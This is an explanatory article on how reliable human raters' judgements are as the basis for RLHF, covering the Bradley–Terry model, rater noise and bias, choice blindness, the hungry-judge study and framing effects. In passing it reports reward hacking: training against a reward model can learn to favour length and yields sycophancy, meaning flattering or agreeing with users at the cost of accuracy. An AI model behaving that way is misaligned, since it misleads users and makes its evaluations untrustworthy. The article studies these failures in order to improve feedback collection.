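# How well human judgement holds up under unusual or manipulated inputs, and what this means for human feedback in AI

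## Using human judgement as a reference for AI systems

AI developers use human judgement where nobody can write down the right answer in advance. People compare chatbot replies, score requests for harmfulness, or say which of two summaries they prefer. The developers then train a model to produce more of what people preferred, or publish the preferences as a measure of the model's quality. A human judgement used as the standard in this way is a *reference judgement*, and a person who compares or scores AI outputs is a *rater*. The best-known method of training on reference judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Psychologists and behavioural economists have spent decades collecting cases in which people's judgements shift with the wording of a question, its format or the alternatives on offer, so reference judgements need testing too.

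### From one choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the rater's task with two replies to a user who writes that they are panicking about giving a presentation tomorrow. Reply A briskly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Reply B opens with sympathy, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting.

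Suppose the rater picks B. The record now holds the user's message, the two replies and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the sympathy or the more specific advice, or may simply have responded to length, since B is twice as long as A. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one reply, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to "B over A" before training. The choice also doesn't show whether B is a good reply. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

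InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for later work, shows most clearly how human judgements are used to train a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, the team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores a reply to a prompt with a single number, higher for the kind of reply that raters prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards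 higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model produced in the first step.

No human labelled anything in that last step. The rater's choice about the nervous presenter now has an indirect effect, through the reward model's scores for replies to prompts that no rater has seen. If the rater chose B for its advice but the reward model learned to reward its length, the trained model will learn to write long replies.

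Production teams usually keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. RLHF has also become one part of a larger training process. For mathematics and some other tasks, a program can check the answer, and developers train on the result. Lambert leaves style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify to preference training. Developers therefore rely most on human judgement where it is hardest to check answers independently.

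### What the Bradley–Terry formula assumes about people

To learn scores from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. If the model scored A and B equally and the rater chose B, the penalty is 0.69, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding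 ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

As a description of people, the formula makes strong assumptions. It treats each reply as having one hidden quality that is the same for every rater, and each choice as a slightly noisy measure of the difference in quality between two replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this means preferences are never circular, one number captures everything that matters, and it makes no difference who does the rating. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

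*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula as an approximation that people can use without believing that human values are literally single numbers. It should be judged by how well it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. By that standard it did respectably in InstructGPT. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of raters kept out of training 69.6 per cent of the time. Raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have.

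But an agreement rate does not show why raters disagree. Assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally close. Under the formula, 73 per cent agreement then means that each rater picks the better reply about 84 per cent of the time and makes a mistake on the rest. Agreement would be the same if 84 per cent of raters always wanted sympathy, 16 per cent never did, and nobody made a mistake. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related formal result that pairwise choices alone do not reveal what mixture of tastes produced them. It also describes circular preferences. Someone may prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and no three scores can reproduce those choices.

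A good fit to the formula doesn't show that raters' choices reflect quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the formula perfectly, but can reverse the choice a rater would make with full attention. The reward model then learns that preference as if it were quality.

### Training signal, measure, authority

RLHF uses human judgements as a training signal. Developers also use human judgement to evaluate finished models, and some treat it as the final authority on what an AI system ought to value. Errors in human judgement cause different problems in each of these roles.

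A model trained on human judgements learns to produce whatever triggers the raters' errors. Errors in evaluation distort the measurement of how well training worked, and both problems can occur together. If raters like long answers, for example, a model that has learned to write them will be rated highly for their length. Ouyang and colleagues also used their contractors' preferences as their main measure of success, and the contractors favoured the outputs of a small InstructGPT model over those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. To reduce the risk that training and evaluation shared the same errors, the team brought in new raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters agreed with the first group about the ranking of the models. This makes the quirks of one workforce an unlikely explanation for the result, but it cannot rule out a weakness that most people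 share. The same limit applies to Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous replies.

Treating human judgement as the final authority on values is a bigger step. A developer cannot look up whether an assistant should comfort the nervous presenter or brief them. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Even within that group, the reference changed with the instructions. The contractors were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

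AI models now do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that using AI judges does not solve the problem, because AI judges, like benchmarks and content moderation, still rely on the assumption that a human rating somewhere measured something stable.

### Noise, bias, distribution shift and adversarial input

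*Noise* is scatter without a consistent direction. A teacher who gives the same essay 62 on Monday and 66 on Thursday, with no tendency to drift upwards, is noisy. Averaging reduces noise. If single ratings scatter by 20 points, the mean of 25 independent ratings scatters by only 4. *Bias* is a shift in a consistent direction, as when a teacher gives higher marks for neat handwriting. Averaging the marks of a thousand such teachers would reduce the noise, but neatly written essays would still score too high.

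*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which psychological strain shifts some raters' preferences in one direction. Aggregating the ratings does not remove this bias, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated, and under the paper's assumptions it carries into the reward. The paper derives this result mathematically and leaves testing on real raters to later work. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. That comparison may well hold, but it does not mean human bias is near zero. Lambert warns in the same book of raters who favour long answers, certain formatting, or replies that merely begin well.

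*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a judge learned from or was tested on and the cases it now faces. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes mistakes in a noisy room, and a British pedestrian in Paris looks the wrong way before crossing the road. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short entry on such parallels, quotes the AI-safety writer Wei Dai, who suggests thinking of a human as a badly designed AI, safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

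An *adversarial input* is one that a person or process has chosen or built to make a judge err or to steer the judge's answer. A phishing email, for example, copies a bank's letterhead because customers check the letterhead. Unlike an input that is merely unusual, it comes from an opponent who keeps trying new letterheads. Training an AI system against a reward model can produce adversarial inputs without anyone intending harm, because the training searches for whatever raters reward. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

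### When there may be no settled preference to measure

People may not always have a judgement before they are asked for one, although all four terms suggest a judgement that exists and then gets distorted. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) sums up two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking gave systematically different answers. For example, people might rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when rating them. Such reversals break *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent procedures give the same ordering. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and asked in what sense a preference exists if the ordering depends on the procedure. Simon (2008) passes on an image from this literature in which preferences are built, as in architecture, more than uncovered, as in archaeology.

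A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. RLHF collects many of these. Lambert, for example, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Few raters will already have a view, and their answer may depend on whether they think of rhyme or humour first. Such answers are still informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one option in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. They object to treating that preference as a fixed quantity, or to training on variation that only reflects the wording or the order of presentation.

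A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. In one data set that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They concede that the line between the two categories is blurry, and they draw it partly by content, since a rater has hardly anything to weigh in a greeting and too much to weigh in a political question.

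Ghafouri and colleagues still think the standard picture is reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views, and face a question that captures those views. They expect many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply to meet these conditions. But raters can interpret the same criterion differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could then choose between the two replies to the presenter with perfect consistency, even though they were answering different questions.

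### How a judgement can fail without an answer key

If a rater marks a reply as correct when it names the wrong US president for 2006, anyone can find the mistake by looking up the answer. A judgement about what is kind, harmful or worth having can't be checked this way, but it can still be wrong by the standards of the person who made it.

A person's judgement may change with a feature that they say is irrelevant. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave a harmfulness score of 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request that the researchers considered equivalent. If the rater agrees that the two requests are for the same thing, at least one score is wrong, though the pair alone doesn't show which. However, a rater who read the first as sabotage and the second as an engineer's question would have had a reason to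 score them differently.

A person may also disown a judgement after reflection. The rater who chose the sympathetic reply might reread both replies, decide that the warm tone had hidden thin advice, and withdraw the choice. We can then tell which judgement to discard, which we can't do from inconsistency alone. But the outcome also depends on how much time the person had to reflect, which arguments they heard and who supplied them. And for situations far from anything people have dealt with, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people have a settled value to discover through reflection.

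Factual judgements can fail in both of these ways, but they can also be checked against the truth. Passing both tests is weaker evidence for a value judgement than it seems, because a firmly held prejudice may pass them too.

A team that plans to rely on human judgements can begin with the tests that need the fewest assumptions. The first is to ask the same people the same question twice, which measures how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. If a rater's scores vary by 15 points on repetition, a 10-point shift after a rewording is not evidence that the wording mattered. The team can then vary the wording, followed by the format and the alternatives offered. These changes can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer, provided the raters accept the versions as equivalent. Unfamiliar cases are harder to test, because the facts themselves change and the team has to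 decide what would count as a correct judgement. Deliberate manipulation adds an opponent who looks for weak points, and training a model on the judgements can automate that search. Repairs come after these tests because they depend on the fault. Adding raters, for example, reduces noise but not a bias they share. Only then can the team decide whether the judgements are fit to train a model, to evaluate one, or to settle what a model should value.

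## Checking whether people give the same answer twice

To run a repeat test, a team mixes some previously rated items in with new ones and checks whether each rater gives the same answer again. This takes little effort, but it only detects inconsistency, so a rater with a consistent bias, such as always scoring long replies highly, will pass.

### Unstable answers in opinion surveys

In the classic repeat test, researchers interviewed the same panel of American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. The same people were much steadier about which party they supported, so general carelessness in interviews is a poor explanation for their changing answers on policy.

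Converse had evidence against the explanation that people had changed their minds in the two years between surveys. If opinions had drifted gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers better than the 1956 answers did, but both predicted them about equally well. He proposed that one group of people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. If a share *s* of people always give the same answer and the rest toss a coin, the rate of agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. An agreement rate of 65 per cent then means that only 30 per cent of people hold an opinion. The model almost perfectly fitted one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse suspected that a small third group had really changed their minds.

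Two answers would also agree 65 per cent of the time if everyone had a fixed opinion but reported the opposite one 23 per cent of the time, because the question was vague or they misread it. The gap between interviews would again make no difference. If Converse was right, most people had no opinion to measure, but on this alternative account the question measured real opinions poorly, and averaging answers to several questions would recover them.

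Converse's best reply was that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard question about it, so the wording worked well enough for people who cared. That doesn't show that everyone else had no view. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same panel and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, partly on the ground that an attitude can vary over time without being absent or random. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related idea from the political scientist John Zaller, that people hold mixed considerations about a political topic and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools could sincerely give opposite answers on two days.

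Jon Krosnick, who studies how people answer surveys, suggested that people answer without having an opinion because they want to be cooperative, avoid looking ignorant, or save effort. Working out a considered answer is tiring, and a plausible one is usually enough to get to the next question. Raters paid by the item have the same incentive. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing Krosnick, note that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. A rating interface that forces a choice between A and B therefore hides some of the raters who have no preference.

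### Noise among professionals

Training and experience don't make people's judgements fully consistent. *Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that gave the same cases to several underwriters and compared the premiums they set. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

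That exercise compared different people, whereas a repeat test compares one person's judgements of the same case at different times. Kahneman and his co-authors call variation in those judgements *occasion noise*, and it is the only part of the scatter that a repeat test measures. Two underwriters could each repeat their own premium exactly every time and still be 55 per cent apart. A rating project therefore needs to measure both how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another.

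### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Few preference data sets allow a repeat test, because the same rater rarely sees the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found an exception in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then searched for pairs of near-identical prompts for which the same rater had scored replies. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

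They chose a threshold of 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' scores, and they treat anything larger as more than ordinary noise. The threshold is too low to justify that. If shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, noise alone will push about 32 per cent of pairs past the threshold.

The paper's figures for how often raters were inconsistent are also hard to reconcile. It reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs, which fits the overall rate of 20 per cent only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied about two-thirds of the pairs. It also reports an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For that to be true, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, but the exact repeats among them differed by only 35. These discrepancies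 make PRISM weaker evidence of how often large reversals happen, though it is still good evidence that they do happen.

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to those with the same prompt, reply and AI model. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, which had gaps of 15 to 90 points, into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Share | Example, with the same rater's two scores |
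|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 |

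These percentages cover only the 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed. We can't conclude from them that 57 per cent of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, or work out what share of exact repeats the raters scored consistently.

The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, coding each one for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. If they couldn't think of such a preference, they leaned towards "non-attitude". They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, along with seven of the eight factual ones, but none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this strong association between content type and category as a sign that the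 categories are meaningful, but some association was bound to appear because they had used content type to sort the cases.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. The rater who scored the geocache answer both 89 and 15 may have misread it once or slipped with the mouse. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but a rater who passes can still misread a later item. Their categories are more convincing as a guide to what to fix. A team can leave greetings out of the training data, tell raters whether to reward neutrality on questions like the one about Kanye West, and find out why a rater gave 47 to a reply that only echoed the user.

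### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Psychologists have also tested whether people recognise their own choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they preferred. On some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall and colleagues (2012) did the same with moral and political attitudes, using a survey form that changed people's answers after they had marked them. People noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and some who missed a change defended the opposite of the position they had marked.

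Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts both experiments and applies the method to AI feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply, labelled as the worker's choice, and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page showed the reply the worker had rejected. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91 per cent, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four. Wu's confidence interval for the miss rate, 86 to 94 per cent, treats the 200 trials as independent, but each worker contributed four, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. Wu also tried the swap on AI judges and trained reward models on swapped labels.

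One worker chose a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. On the next page, it had been swapped for a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised this one as "specific and accurate". But only 42 of the 200 justifications were clearly based on the substituted reply. Another 69 matched the reply the worker had chosen, even though the substitute was on the screen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it at the time and assumed it was a fault on the website, or they may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them.

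Missing a swap does not prove that the worker's first choice was wrong or unstable. The worker could have read both replies carefully, picked the better one and then trusted the page, which had no A or B label and did not show the other reply for comparison. The 39 people who missed every swap might well have made the same choices again, but Wu leaves repeat testing to future work. Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality, since the workers agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. People have little reason to remember a choice between two replies that seem equally good.

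The 91 per cent is also not an error rate for preference data, because an ordinary rating platform stores the rater's click and does not deliberately swap it. The experiment is more troubling for teams that rely on raters to explain their choices or to spot mistakes in the record. If people can write a sensible justification for a choice they did not make, their written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose as they did in other cases. Recording mistakes do happen, and Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples.

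Choice blindness also affects how to design a repeat test. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices of faces carried over into people's later choices, and others in which secretly reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote. A false record of an earlier answer can therefore change the next one. Even an accurate record gives raters something to copy, so a team should not show them their first answers before the second round.

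### Fatigue, hunger and mood

People may judge the same item differently on two occasions because they are tired, hungry or upset on one of them. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, but the rate recovered after the break. The researchers suggested that a long run of decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easiest ruling and refuse the request. They could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood accounted for the recovery.

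No judge in the study ruled on the same case twice. It compared different prisoners heard early and late in a session, which works only if their cases were similar. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think they were: the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, the judges didn't know the details of upcoming cases, and the seriousness of the offences did not rise or fall with the order.

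In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) reviews an early objection by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer were usually heard last and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues responded that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not say whether it was as large.

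His own objection is about timing. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who never tires but avoids starting long cases just before lunch would still make a smaller share of favourable rulings then. Glöckner calculates that with five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases would be short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings would therefore fall from about 36 per cent overall to about 13 per cent among the cases the judge could still finish. The postponed long case then opens the next session, which raises the rate of favourable rulings after the break. Glöckner's simulation of such a judge produced a decline similar in size to the one in the real data.

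Glöckner's simulation assumes that judges could guess how long the next case would take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, while Danziger and colleagues say that the judges had no details in advance. But Glöckner also found a decline when the simulated judges couldn't anticipate a case's length, once he copied the original study's practice of dropping the last 5 per cent of cases in each session and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly. The pattern could therefore have arisen without fatigue, though his simulations can't establish whether it did.

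The size of the effect is another reason to doubt it. Glöckner converts the drop into a difference of nearly two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people for the kind of mental depletion that Danziger and colleagues had in mind, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, published in Nautilus, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect as large as the one in the parole data, and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that legal scholars use this doubtful finding to make automated decision aids look good by comparison. Fatigue may still affect judgement, but these rulings are poor evidence of how large that effect is.

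There is even less evidence about raters of AI outputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* presents a still untested model, which assumes that people who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper's evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the numbers in its model are invented. If 20 per cent of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for comfort rises by 3 points. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors similar. With groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters give only about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

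The paper predicts that raters will prefer comforting replies more strongly as they see more distressing content. Only companies with records on individual raters can check this. A rating team can run a cleaner test than the parole study by giving raters some of the same items early and late in their shifts, in random order. Random label changes in both directions would indicate noise. If labels moved mostly towards "harmless" or towards the warmer reply as the shift went on, the rater's state would be a plausible cause.

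### A worked example with harm labels

Suppose a team wants to label 10,000 user requests as harmful or harmless. Two weeks after the first round of a pilot, it hides repeated requests among new ones, and raters give the repeats the same label as before 80 per cent of the time. How often is a single label a random slip?

Assume that each rater has a settled answer to every request and gives the opposite one with probability *p*. Assume also that slips are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two labels agree if the rater slips neither time or both times:

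P(same label twice) = (1 − p)² + p²

Setting this to 0.80 gives *p* = 0.113, so about 11.3 per cent of single labels are slips. This rate is lower than the 20 per cent disagreement rate because a slip in either of the two labels can cause a mismatch. With only 100 repeats in the pilot, the true agreement rate could easily be 72 or 88 per cent, which puts *p* between 6 and 17 per cent.

Now suppose that three raters with the same settled answer label each request and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them slip:

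P(majority slips) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

This comes to about 3.5 per cent. Across 10,000 requests, slips fall from roughly 1,130 to 350. Five raters would bring them down to about 120.

Memory can distort the calculation. If raters remember and copy their first label on a quarter of the repeats, the same 80 per cent agreement means a flip rate of about 16 per cent, and a majority of three still errs nearly 7 per cent of the time. A longer gap between rounds helps, as does having many other items in between.

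The slips may also be concentrated in some requests. Agreement would again be 80 per cent if raters were perfectly steady on 60 per cent of requests and answered at random on the rest, as in Converse's model. A majority of three random labels is still random, so adding raters would not help with those requests. Two or three yes-or-no labels per request from the same rater can't distinguish this pattern from evenly spread slips. With four, the labels would split two-two on 6 per cent of requests if the slips were evenly spread, and on 15 per cent under Converse's model. Looking at which requests raters reverse, and offering a "can't tell" option, would be less work.

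Raters may not share a settled answer. If slips were the only problem, two raters would agree with each other as often as each agrees with themselves. If pairs of raters instead agree on only 65 per cent of requests, then under the same assumptions their settled answers match on 75 per cent. A majority vote on the other 25 per cent depends on who is on the panel, and the team will have to look at the raters' instructions or values.

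Dropping the least consistent raters to reduce slips can change the verdicts. In a second data set, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across similar prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. The scale may explain some of that link, since a rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to vary by 15 points.

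A majority vote can even reinforce a bias that the raters share. Suppose they all tend to treat the word "kill" as a sign of harm, even when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. If a single rater wrongly judges that request harmful 88.7 per cent of the time, a majority of three will do so 96.5 per cent of the time. In the repeat test, this mistake looks like agreement. To expose it, the team has to ask raters about the same request in different words, for instance with "stop" in place of "kill".

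## Checking whether the wording changes the answer

A rewording test describes the same facts in different words and checks whether people's judgement changes, for example by replacing "kill" with "stop" in a request about a frozen process. Such a change in judgement is called a *framing effect*. The test only works if the two versions mean the same thing, and researchers still argue about whether the two versions in the best-known example do.

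### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

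| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose certain programme | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 78% |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both rows. The gamble is also the same, with a one-in-three chance that everyone survives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. On average it saves 200 people (1/3 × 600), the same as the certain programme. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives can reasonably choose the certain programme, but should then choose it under both wordings.

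Each participant answered only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, 72 per cent of people would choose the certain programme under the first wording and only 22 per cent under the second, so at least half would switch. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians. They compared it to the way two mountains can seem to swap heights when the viewer moves.

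### Three explanations for the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with *prospect theory*, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The word "saved" tends to make them start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "will die" tends to make them start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

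The theory also assumes that each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, just as the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When people count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths are a loss of 20.0, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is a loss of only 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

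People also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which strengthens both preferences. The theory also includes *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but this doesn't produce the reversal. If every death felt twice as bad, the two figures would become 40.0 and 32.7, and people would still prefer the gamble.

A simpler explanation, *fuzzy-trace theory*, is that people mostly ignore the numbers and compare the gist of each option. Under the first wording, the certain programme means some people will be saved, and the gamble means either some or none will be. Saving some is better than saving none, so people choose the certain programme. Under the second wording, the certain programme means some people will die, whereas with the gamble perhaps nobody will, so people choose the gamble.

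In 2010, the psychologists Kühberger and Tanner tested the two theories against each other. They used similar problems about water contamination, crops, fish and forests, but deleted part of the gamble's description. In one version they removed the outcome in which the number saved or lost was zero, so people read, for example, only that there was a one-third chance that everyone is saved. Prospect theory gives zero no value, so it predicts the same framing effect as before. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because both options now mean "some are saved".

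Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, report that with the full description, people chose the gamble 30 per cent of the time under the positive wording and 61 per cent under the negative wording. Without the zero outcome, the figures were 52 and 48 per cent. When only the zero outcome remained, they were 23 and 78 per cent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China and report that the main findings held. The findings also held in two further studies that varied the odds and made one option better on average.

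A third explanation is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". People often use numbers this way in conversation, so someone who says they have £20 for a taxi may well have £25. The certain programme is then better than the gamble under the first wording, because it might save more than 200 people, and worse under the second, because more than 400 might die. People who switched would have given sensible answers to two different problems.

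The original wording allows the "at least" reading because it accounts for all 600 people in the gamble but only 200 or 400 of them in the certain programme. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment in which James Druckman told participants that, under the certain programme, 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. The framing effect disappeared. This result fits the "at least" explanation, since the two numbers add up to 600, but it also fits the other two theories, because participants saw the gain and the loss together.

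The deletion experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Without the zero outcome in the gamble, both options leave something out, and a reader who fills in the gaps has less reason to favour either. The result counts against prospect theory's explanation but doesn't show that fuzzy-trace theory is right. A team that rewords its items should check that each version gives the same facts in full before it blames the raters for a difference.

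### When the choice of words carries information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full earlier, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that somebody has been drinking from it. Similarly, a surgeon who quotes an operation's death rate instead of its survival rate may be hinting that the rate is worrying, so a patient who becomes more cautious is responding to evidence.

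This is a good defence of people who respond to labels on a single quality, such as minced beef described as 80 per cent lean or 20 per cent fat. A shopper may not know how much fat is normal and may take the mention of fat as a warning. Kühberger notes that such effects shrink or disappear when people can try the product, as they should if people were using the label to fill in missing information. But he also reports that most researchers favour a different explanation, in which positive words bring positive thoughts to mind. Tasting the beef could weaken those associations too.

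The defence works less well for the disease problem, because the story already gives the starting point of 600 expected deaths. Respondents might still have taken "200 people will be saved" as a hint that the speaker recommended the programme.

Some of the choices about money that Tversky and Kahneman collected are even harder to defend. In one game, players had a 75 per cent chance of going out in the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would get if they survived, either a certain $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Another group saw the same game with the odds multiplied out, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, and only 42 per cent chose the $30. Both groups were told all the odds, and one participant in ten played for real money. The two-stage description seems to have made the $30 feel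 certain, although players had only a 25 per cent chance of getting it.

In another problem, people made two choices together, and 73 per cent picked a pair that gave them a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whatever happens. All 86 people who were shown the two combinations with the amounts added up chose the better one, which is strong evidence that picking the worse pair was a mistake.

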